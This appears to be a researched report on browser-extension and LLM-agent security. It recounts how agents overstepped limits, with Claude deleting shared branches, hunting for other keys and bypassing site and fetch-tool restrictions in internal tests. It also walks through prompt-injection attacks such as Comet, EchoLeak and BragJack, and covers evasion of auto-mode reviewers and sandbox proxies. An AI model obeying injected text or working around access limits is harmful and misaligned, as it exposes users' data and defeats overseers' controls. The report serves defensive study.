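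Some of the delay looks avoidable. Hsu and colleagues found three screenshot extensions with identical code that Google removed in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. Moreno and colleagues built a tool that groups extensions by behaviour, and estimated that 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembled one Google had already removed. The 86% is approximate because the tool was right about 83% of the time in tests, but checking new submissions against past removals seems an obvious improvement.

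### Removal and its limits

Removing an extension from the store stops new installations, but existing copies keep running until the browser disables them or the user deletes them. Since version 117, Chrome has disabled installed extensions that Google labels as malware and warned users about other extensions removed from the store. Disabling malware this way resembles the kill bit that Microsoft used against ActiveX controls, except that users do not have to install a patch.

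Disabling an extension cannot recover the data it has already sent. Cyberhaven distributed a clean version through the same automatic updates that had delivered the hostile one, but it still had to ask customers to change passwords and search their logs for suspicious activity. A stolen login cookie can still work from another computer after the extension is removed.

Stores can also remove an extension before it does any harm. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a developer tool with more than 1.6 million installations, after a security company found hidden code in it for collecting browsing history, according to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026). The code was switched off, and initial findings showed no sign that it had sent any data.

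An extension banned from one store may survive in another because each store makes its own decisions. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) examined 79 extensions that Google had removed as malware and that also had a version for Edge. Microsoft had removed 43 of the Edge versions. Among those that remained, the researchers confirmed 11 as malicious, with almost 134,000 users. These 11 had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google's removal, and some had received updates. When the researchers reported the seven that were still malicious and available in December 2025, Microsoft removed five within a day. Similarly, Google had removed the right-click extension in the Socket report from Chrome's store while the Edge version was still serving malware. The attackers had given the Edge version a new server address in an update on 14 August. By 2 September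 the extension was gone from both stores, though TechSpot warned that people might still have to uninstall it themselves.

Google sometimes reverses a removal. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had been labelled malware at some point and had returned to the store after a removal. Google removed and reinstated one of them several times without any change to its code, which suggests that honest developers can lose users because of a mistake. Other developers return with a cleaned-up version. Three extensions from one developer were available again in early 2026 after Google had removed them for copying people's conversations with AI chatbots.

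ExtensionTotal, which counted the 36 extensions compromised around the time of the Cyberhaven attack, recommends that organisations block automatic updates and allow only versions they have approved. This policy would have kept out version 24.10.4. But someone would also have to examine and approve each security fix before employees get it, which is realistic for a company with an IT department and a short list of extensions, but not for most people at home.

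## LLM agents receive users' files, accounts and browsers, 2023–2026

Some browser extensions now give a language model control of the browser. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, for example, can read pages, open tabs and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Other agents work in a programmer's terminal or search a company's mail. Between 2023 and 2026, vendors gave language models much of the authority that Word macros had in 1995, along with access to online accounts that few people had then.

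### How text becomes an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or click a button, so an agent combines the model with ordinary software that can. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, describe how the two work together in a loop:

1. The software assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request.
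2. The model replies in an agreed format, naming a tool and the details it needs, such as a page to open or words to type into a box.
3. The software carries out the action.
4. The software adds the result, such as the text of the new page, to the model's input.
5. The model proposes another action, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

A browsing agent may need only four tools, which open an address, extract a page's content, type text and submit a form. With these it can shop, send webmail or change a password. By May 2025 the best agent in Mudryi and colleagues' comparison completed 89% of the tasks in a common test on 15 popular websites.

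The software uses the user's authority at step 3. It usually runs under the user's account, so Windows lets it open any file the user can open. When it visits a website, the browser sends the user's cookies, and the site treats the visit as the user's own. Neither Windows nor the website can distinguish an action the user wanted from one the model proposed because of a sentence it had just read.

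Browser Use, an open-source agent, can give the model a placeholder for a password, which the software replaces with the real password just before typing. This hides the password from the company that runs the model, but someone who controls the model's replies can still influence where the software types it. Mudryi and colleagues bypassed Browser Use's check on which sites the agent may visit and built a working attack that stole credentials.

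### The main kinds of agent

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and sorts them into chatbots with tools, browser agents and agents for companies. The table below groups agents by how they get their authority and leaves out the approval prompts and sandboxes that vendors have started to add.

| Kind of agent | Typical work | Authority it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Editing a program's files and running tests | Everything the developer's account can read, change or run |
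| Browser agent | Research, shopping and filling in forms | Every website where the user is logged in |
| Assistant connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common way to link agents to outside tools and data) | Searching mail, documents and calendars | The access the user granted to each connected service |
| Agent extended by skills (installable packages of instructions, and often code) | Whatever the skill describes | Whatever the agent already had |

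Giving an agent access to a user's browser can also give it access to the user's accounts. According to its Chrome Web Store page, *browse*, a small extension updated in November 2026, lets a coding agent on the user's computer operate browser tabs, including through MCP. Its developer says that agents use only the tabs they open or the user shares, and that logins and payments stay with the user. But if the user is already logged in to a site, a tab the agent opens there will normally be logged in too.

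OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has even more authority. It takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, runs commands on the user's computer and controls a browser. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research examined its code as of February 2026 and found that it typically runs with the user's privileges and that its main session has no sandbox by default. An attacker who gained control of OpenClaw could therefore make it change its own settings and turn off its security features, much as the Melissa virus began by lowering Word's macro security.

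### One stream of text

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page about growing tomatoes. The agent can also read the user's files and send mail. Someone has added a sentence to the page telling any assistant that reads it to email the file shopping-list.txt to the page's author.

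The agent's software fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, which now contains the following, in this order:

| Part of the input | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and a list of tools | The agent's developer |
| The request for a summary | The user |
| Three paragraphs about tomatoes | The page's author |
| The sentence about shopping-list.txt | The page's author, or anyone who can post a comment there |

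The model receives all four parts as one sequence. Developers can add labels that show where the page begins and ends, but the labels are in the same sequence, and the model has to learn to treat them as boundaries. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. It only predicts what text is likely to come next.

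The model may reply with a summary of the page. Developers train models to ignore sentences like the one about the shopping list, and current models often do. But the model may instead reply with a request to open shopping-list.txt. The software then opens the file, which the user is allowed to read, and adds its contents to the input. The model's next reply is a request to email those contents.

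Every permission check in this example works correctly, as the checks did at Tymshare in Hardy's account of the confused deputy. The user is allowed to read the file and send mail, and the agent acts with the user's permissions, but whoever wrote the page decides how the agent uses them.

### How the problem got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early language model, was asked to translate text that told it to ignore its directions and write a taunt. It wrote the taunt instead of translating the text. The next day Simon Willison, who had explained the Greasemonkey flaw in 2005, named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022).

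In September 2022, Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data the same way. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, published the same month, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the designs of the time.

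In these early examples, attackers typed their text straight into the program. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead leave instructions on a web page and wait for someone else's assistant to read them. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser, followed instructions that human readers couldn't see. Greshake and colleagues argued that processing such text was comparable to running arbitrary code. They also foresaw worms that would spread when a mail assistant read a message and sent copies to other people, as Melissa's macro had done.

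### Comet and other browsers

In July 2025 Brave, a browser company building its own agent, tested a competitor, Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes an attack that started with hidden text in a Reddit comment. When the user clicked a button to summarize the page, Comet's assistant instead followed instructions in the hidden text. It found the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the account.

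The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading Gmail, but it did not stop the agent, because the agent opened Gmail as the user would. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib conclude that this policy and similar protections become "effectively useless" when an assistant follows instructions from a hostile page.

Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults in Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work in Brave's final test on 13 August. Brave published its findings on 20 August, and further tests after that showed that the problem was still not fully solved.

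The problem also affected other browsers. In October 2025, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reported another flaw in Comet and one in another browser, Fellou. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, the company Zenity Labs made five AI browsers act against their users, without the users clicking anything, through ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post.

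A University of Washington team studied seven browsers with agents and reported in April 2026 that four gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy. The team attacked one of the four, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, using a website embedded in another page to steal information from that page. It found the conditions for similar attacks in the other three. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and Firefox's AI Mode, which had the fewest capabilities, was the least risky.

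The team also found that some agents mixed information from different websites when they condensed their memories. An agent might refuse an instruction at first but later find it in its memory without a reliable record of its source.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that agents frequently broke the policy even when nobody was attacking them. This is partly because people ask agents to carry data from one site to another, for example by booking a hotel and adding the dates to a calendar. People had always done this themselves by copying and pasting, while the browser stopped scripts from doing it.

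### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending the employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain the attack:

1. The attacker sends a message worded like ordinary business correspondence, with instructions for Copilot in it.
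2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the message along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential details.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker.

Microsoft had defended against this kind of attack with a detector for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites from which the program could load images. The researchers bypassed all three. The list of sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the researchers used it as a second confused deputy.

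Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs published its findings in June, and Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral consider EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft in a working product. That claim is doubtful, because Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

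Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. Copilot could not send email by itself, but loading a picture was enough to get the data out.

### BragJack: an extension that steers the agent

According to *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026), the researcher Gal Weizman showed in September 2026 that a single malicious extension could take control of the AI assistants in five browser products: Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The extension needed only permission to change pages and redirect network requests, which people routinely give an ad blocker.

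Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, explains that in BragJack the extension redirected traffic and gave the agent a complete set of instructions. It did this with features including Declarative Net Request, which criminals had already used to strip websites' security policies. In ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker hides a sentence in a page and hopes that the model will follow it.

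In Weizman's demonstrations, hijacked agents read local files and browsing history, took screenshots, used the camera and microphone, and summarized the user's email for the attacker. Trent does not say which of these actions worked in which product. An extension that can change every page could already read webmail, but not files on the disk. BragJack got around that limit by steering an agent that had more authority than the extension.

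Researchers had found a similar flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that spring. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reports that even extensions with minimal permissions could inject prompts and use the agent to reach files, emails and code. A permission warning covers what an extension can do by itself, so it is of little help to users if the extension can also instruct an agent.

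BragJack works only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension, but criminals have repeatedly bought or built extensions with thousands of users. Google and Microsoft patched their browsers, and other vendors paid Weizman for the discovery. 窓の杜's *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026) told readers they could relax for now because Chrome and Edge were already fixed. These fixes may well last longer than Perplexity's first attempts, because keeping extensions away from an agent's instructions is a conventional engineering task. Chrome has separated extensions from web pages in a similar way since 2009.

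### Two penetration tests

Eykholt and colleagues also describe two penetration tests, or authorized attempts to break into a system, that they ran in 2025 on companies' own agent products. They wanted to know whether formal reviews and stricter coding standards had made these products safer than open-source agents, but they found similar weaknesses in both kinds of agent.

The first product helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone who could see a project could report a bug, and the project's owner started the assistant by adding a tag to the report. The testers used formatting to hide instructions in a report, so it looked harmless to the owner, but the assistant read the hidden text. In a review after the test, the product's developers said that adding the tag amounted to consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent".

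The assistant was restricted to commands on an approved list. Two of these commands had little-known options for running other programs, so the testers could run anything. They then found that the assistant's environment could reach storage containing copies of other projects. The company's monitoring did not raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let people build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run code without going through the model. Files from one session remained available in later sessions, where another user might find them.

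Most of these faults would have been familiar in 2000. The list of approved commands failed because the people who wrote it did not know everything the commands could do. Microsoft's "safe for scripting" label similarly depended on developers knowing everything a control could do. Two tests by one team cannot show how common such faults are, but they show that some companies connected agents to important systems without taking well-known precautions. Prompt injection was newer, and it mattered mainly in the first test, where it let an outsider reach the older faults.

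The AI Now Institute found that a coding agent asked to check other people's code for security risks could follow instructions hidden in that code and run malicious programs on the user's computer.

### What agents share with macros and ActiveX

Many security writers see agents as a repeat of earlier mistakes. McCloskey's *architecture of a nightmare* draws a parallel with the period when one Word document could compromise a whole network. Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* asks whether browsers with agents are the new Flash, a browser plug-in notorious for security flaws.

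The closest similarity is that material people treat as data can carry commands. Eric Lawrence, who has worked on Office and Internet Explorer at Microsoft, discusses this in *AI Injection Attacks*, on the blog text/plain, under the heading "Nothing New Under the Sun". He points to buffer overflows, where a computer mistakes data for code, and to web pages, which mix text with scripts. EchoLeak needed only the characters in a message, which CIAC in 1995 had thought safe to display.

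A second similarity is ambient authority, which means that a program can use the user's access without requesting it for each action. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) found that browser agents automatically reuse the user's cookies, so text from one website could make an agent fetch private data from another. The security company compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in.

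Trail of Bits wants to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Once an agent's conversation contained material from one website, the agent could send requests only to that site, and once it contained material from two, the agent could send none. This rule would have kept the Comet attack from going beyond Reddit, but it would also block many ordinary tasks, such as copying a hotel booking into a calendar, which is why it is difficult to choose limits for agents.

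Vendors have also put convenience first again. Lawrence thinks AI companies keep giving agents more power because each fears losing the market to a less cautious rival, and the University of Washington researchers also blame competitive pressure. According to Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, Windows 95 let almost any program change any data, and developers came to rely on this. Microsoft could not remove that access without breaking thousands of programs. If people build their work around agents that can reach everything, vendors will face a similar problem when they try to take access away.

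Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* (2026) takes the comparison furthest. It likens today's agents to early personal computers, which let any program overwrite any part of memory, and predicts that the old attacks and remedies will return on a shorter timescale. In March 2026 it argued that an agent worm on the scale of the 1988 Morris worm, which spread through the early internet, needed only a large enough population of connected agents.

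### Where the comparison breaks down

That forecast is probably right about the attacks but less certain to be right about the remedies. Second Thoughts notes that when Windows 95 came out, engineers already knew how to build a secure operating system, and Microsoft's problem was moving its customers to one. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to build a general-purpose agent that is secure by design.

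An LLM agent's input has no formal boundary between text and instructions. Word stores macros separately from a document's text, so it can disable the macros and still display the text. Microsoft's 2022 macro block depends on this separation. An agent cannot disable the instructions in an email and read the rest, because the same sentence can be both information and an instruction. If an email says "Please send me the report by Friday", the user may only want it summarized, but an agent trying to help might send the report.

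David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities would have protected Hardy's compiler, but no comparable change would make a model reliably distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's. David C advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what a confused model can do. Writers who stress the likeness give similar advice, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether a complete fix will ever exist. For current models, David C has the stronger case. Lawrence admits not knowing whether a model could keep instructions and data apart.

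An agent's behaviour can also vary from one run to the next. Concept did the same thing on every computer, so an antivirus company could analyse it once and recognize it afterwards. A model's reply depends on everything in its input and often partly on chance, so it may ignore an instruction in one conversation and follow it in the next. Testers can estimate how often an attack succeeds but cannot show that it never will. If a model resisted 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

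Attackers can also practise. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested gave detailed feedback on failed attempts, and anyone could rehearse on their own project before attacking somebody else's. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that a model given only a goal might work out the steps itself, whereas a macro writer had to program each one.

The same flexibility gives agents a defence that macros never had. A model can recognise that a page about tomatoes has no legitimate reason to request the user's shopping list, and refuse without asking the user. Word ran Melissa's code with no way to judge whether mailing a document to 50 people made sense.

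But the attacker can write part of the text the model bases that judgement on. Trail of Bits told agents in tests that they were handling only local, trusted material, and found that the models' safety training was no real obstacle. Criminals used the same approach on people in 2014, with documents that explained why the reader should enable macros. Models have improved since many of these tests, although Zenity Labs still succeeded against five browsers in 2026. Judgement also protects the user only if it controls what the software does. In IBM's second test, the model recognized the danger but the code ran anyway.

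## Approval prompts, sandboxes and separate accounts for agents, 2025–2026

The software around a model can stop an action the model proposes, either by asking the user for approval first or by making the action impossible. Anthropic has published detailed figures on both methods for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The company is measuring its own product, so the design of each test matters as much as the result.

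### Asking before each action

At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk. They were much better placed than an office worker deciding whether to enable a macro. Even so, within weeks many were approving requests without much thought. Users approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

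As with User Account Control, a high approval rate proves little by itself. The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had told Claude Code to stop asking about commands or had switched off its permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of users had written standing rules to approve certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any program it wrote.

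Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Microsoft had worried about the same habituation in Vista. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might refuse more often.

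Some attacks didn't have to get past a prompt. Claude Code read a project's settings as it started, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in the settings file, and the command would run when a developer opened the project to look at it. Word's AutoOpen macros had worked in much the same way. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

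Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day for 250 working days, or 50,000 a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 50 harmful requests a year, about one a week. If a busy user examines one request in twenty, recognizes every harmful one among them and approves all the others, the user will stop two or three harmful requests on average, and 47 or 48 will go ahead. If the user instead stopped 13.6% of harmful requests, the testers' overall rate, about 43 would still go ahead.

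In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox in which Claude Code could run commands without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. In the example, that leaves 32 prompts a day. If the harmful requests are all among those 32, and the user still examines ten a day, the user will catch 31% of the harmful requests instead of 5%, but about 34 a year will still go ahead.

### A second model gives the approval

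Anthropic then built "auto mode", in which another model takes over most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later.
2. A second model checks everything else, including commands and web requests. It sees what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.
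3. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards no. If the answer is no, it reasons about the action at more length and decides again.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

The second model is harder to mislead because it does not see the agent's arguments that an action is safe or the text of a hostile web page. If such a page leads the agent to propose sending passwords to an unknown website, the second model can still detect that the user never requested this.

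In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change to a program as permission to overwrite the project's history.

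The table applies these figures to the 50 harmful requests in the example.

| Arrangement | Prompts in a year | Harmful requests that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every request, ten examined a day | 50,000 | 47 or 48 |
| A sandbox that removes 84% of prompts, ten examined a day | 8,000 | About 34 |
| A second model that misses 17% | Few | 8 or 9 |

Auto mode also did far better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 commands they saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so asking them as well would have raised the total only to 943. But the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a careful developer may help more when recognizing the danger requires knowing the project.

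Auto mode's value against prompt injection is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hostile text. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The benefit of an automatic reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when that model had full access and 6% of the time when OpenAI's own reviewer was on.

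The testers developed these attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the new ones. In a different test, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adjust the attack over 100 attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Microsoft's 2022 macro block also removed a prompt, but it blocked the macros by default, whereas auto mode lets most actions go ahead. The evidence supports making auto mode the default for people who had been approving prompts without reading them or had turned them off. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who read each request carefully, and it still recommends human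 review for risky changes to live systems.

### Limits on files, network and credentials

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains what Claude Code's sandbox limits:

1. *Files.* The operating system stops the agent's commands from changing anything outside the project folder.
2. *Network.* The commands have no direct connection to the internet. They must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an approved list and asks the user about new ones.
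3. *Other programs.* Any program that a command starts has the same limits, so the agent cannot escape them by writing a script and running it.
4. *Credentials.* When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's key to GitHub stays outside the sandbox. The agent has a weaker key that works only with another proxy. This proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the project, and then adds the real key.

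An agent needs both file and network limits. With only file limits, a hijacked agent could read the user's private keys and send them to an attacker. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode had this weakness. With only network limits, the agent could change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and that program could connect to anything.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Anthropic notes in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, while the agent's own file tools and any MCP servers (the programs that connect it to outside services) run directly on the user's computer. To restrict these too, a user has to put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

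Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because it didn't expect the typical user to understand shell commands. Users select a folder to share, and commands inside the machine cannot access the user's other files. For each folder, Cowork can allow reading only, reading and writing, or writing without deleting. One drawback for companies is that the isolation also prevents their security software from inspecting what happens inside the virtual machine.

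An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why limits on an agent's access matter even when the model is good at detecting attacks. A researcher emailed a colleague instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked like a routine task, but one step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran them. In 25 trials of the same instructions, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, Claude had no reason to treat them as a stranger's, and a second model checking actions against the user's wishes would have had the same difficulty. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft every time.

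### When the leak uses a permitted channel

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of allowed network destinations included them. An outside researcher found that an attacker could use this to steal files. A hostile document in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

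Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there, which in this case included uploading files to any customer's account. The company changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own key, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. It also noticed a pattern in its failures, in which the widely used isolation software held up and the proxy it had written itself failed.

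That repair worked because Cowork never needs to use a stranger's account. Mail is harder because the task is to write to other people. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer routine messages, and one message contains hidden instructions to reply with last month's invoices. The agent needs to read the mailbox and send replies. A sandbox can block access to the user's other files and to every server except the mail server, but the invoices are in the mailbox and the reply goes through the permitted server.

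Narrower limits would help with some of this. The software could let the agent see only the conversation it is answering, so that it could not read the invoices. It could also let the agent write drafts but require the user to send them. This is still an approval prompt, but it shows a finished letter instead of a command, and people are used to reading a letter before they send it. With 200 drafts a day, they would probably stop reading these too.

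### Separate accounts

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the agent may still act under the user's name. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a temporary key with fewer rights. Cancelling that key does not affect the user's access. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mixture.

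Microsoft began testing separate Windows accounts for agents in late 2025. If an agent has its own account, ordinary file permissions can give the user access to a folder but deny it to the agent. Logs can also record whether the user or the agent opened a file.

A Windows account has no effect on websites, however. If the agent uses a browser in which the user is logged in, websites still treat it as the user. The account's permissions also last from one task to the next, so an agent that needed the tax folder in April will still have access to it in May unless somebody removes the permission.

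### Boundaries between websites

Trail of Bits showed in January 2026 several ways a browser agent can carry data from one website to another. The simplest was to tell the agent to put the user's name in a web address and open it. Blocking unknown websites did not prevent such leaks, because the testers could have the agent open a made-up address ending in wikipedia.org, with the stolen data as the first part of the name. The page did not exist, but the computer still had to look up the address, and someone watching unencrypted lookups could read the data. The testers also sent data out through Google searches by adding rare words whose use a website owner can monitor with a Google tool.

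Data can also flow in the other direction. A hostile page included a login link for an account the testers controlled. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link and logged the user in to that account without telling them. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

The quickest remedy that Trail of Bits recommends is to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies. A hijacked agent could then see only public web pages. But the agent couldn't check the user's orders or book a hotel with the user's account unless the user logged in again to each site. Another option is to give the agent a narrow tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, instead of a browser that can open any site. This requires dozens of tools and leaves out unusual websites.

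Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal is to stop an agent from contacting other sites once it has read one. This would block most of these attacks, but not those that stay within a single site. In another test, the company sent a hostile direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected the names of contacts or pieces of other conversations. If the agent could also type on the page, it could send these back through Instagram's own chat.

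Google announced a more flexible limit for Chrome's agent in December 2025. For each task, the agent may read some websites, and may click and type only on certain ones. A component that does not see the web pages decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. This lets an agent booking a hotel access the user's calendar, which the stricter rule would prevent. The limit gives less protection if a site the task needs contains the attacker's text.

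### Permissions for one task

Google's limit depends on the task, while a browser extension's manifest stays the same. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why a fixed list of permissions suits agents badly. A phone app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code. An agent's purpose comes from the user's latest request, so a list made in advance would have to cover everything the user might request. For a general assistant, that means nearly everything the user can do.

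In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 7745, a bug report on the code-sharing site GitLab, and say that someone is working on it. The least privilege for this task is permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no access to the rest of GitLab or to other sites where the user is logged in. A hidden instruction to copy a private project would fail because the agent would not have the access it needed.

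Producing such a list automatically is much harder. Requests are often vague, and the missing details may be in text that an attacker could have written. If issue 7745 refers to a second issue, a good summary may require reading both, but a hostile issue could refer to something private. Software that sets permissions using only the user's words will sometimes grant too little, but if it also reads the page, the page's author can influence the permissions.

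Follow-up requests cause another difficulty. Suppose the user next asks for a summary of issue 7745. The software could clear the agent's memory and work out permissions from scratch, which is safe but loses useful context. If it instead adds new permissions to the old ones, the agent accumulates authority while the stranger's text is still in its memory.

The software also has to enforce the permissions at a point where it can tell what an action does. A rule about mouse clicks is of little use, because a click at the same place on the screen may post a comment on one page and delete a project on another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a browser-agent sandbox that checks the messages the browser sends to a website. Posting a comment produces a recognizable message whether the agent clicks a button or presses a key. The method depends on the website's developers to supply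 information about what the messages mean.

Another design, CaMeL, has the agent write out its plan as a short program. Ordinary software can then trace where the data would go and check this against the user's request. CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. That is a small loss for a much firmer guarantee. However, CaMeL works only where the agent has well-defined tools, such as one for sending mail, and not just a mouse and keyboard.

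### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do more than its user wanted even when nobody has tampered with it or with anything it reads. Anthropic's engineers recorded a case where a user asked Claude to clean up a project's old branches, and it deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. In another case, the agent searched the computer for other keys it could use after a login failed. Labels showing where a file came from would not have helped in either case, because no stranger's text was involved.

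Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites. One of its four categories covers cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access key or a fee. Another covers cases where it got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic says the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

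An enforced limit, unlike an instruction, does not depend on the model's judgment. A company can tell an agent to spend no more than $50, or it can give the agent a prepaid card with $50 on it. The model reads the instruction along with the task and everything it has learned along the way, and it may conclude that the user would want to spend $60 to finish the job. The card declines a $60 payment regardless of the model's reasons. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about security checks that rely on a model, which nobody can prove will always work.

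But an enforced limit protects only what it covers. Claude still found a way past the fetch tool's limits. Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Criminals took weeks or months to replace macros, but an agent can try several ways around an obstacle within minutes, just to finish its task.

Software can treat repeated refusals as a warning. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it also tells Claude not to look for a way around the block, but Claude might not follow that instruction. After three consecutive refusals, Claude Code stops and asks the user, whether or not Claude cooperates. If no user is available to answer, it ends the session.

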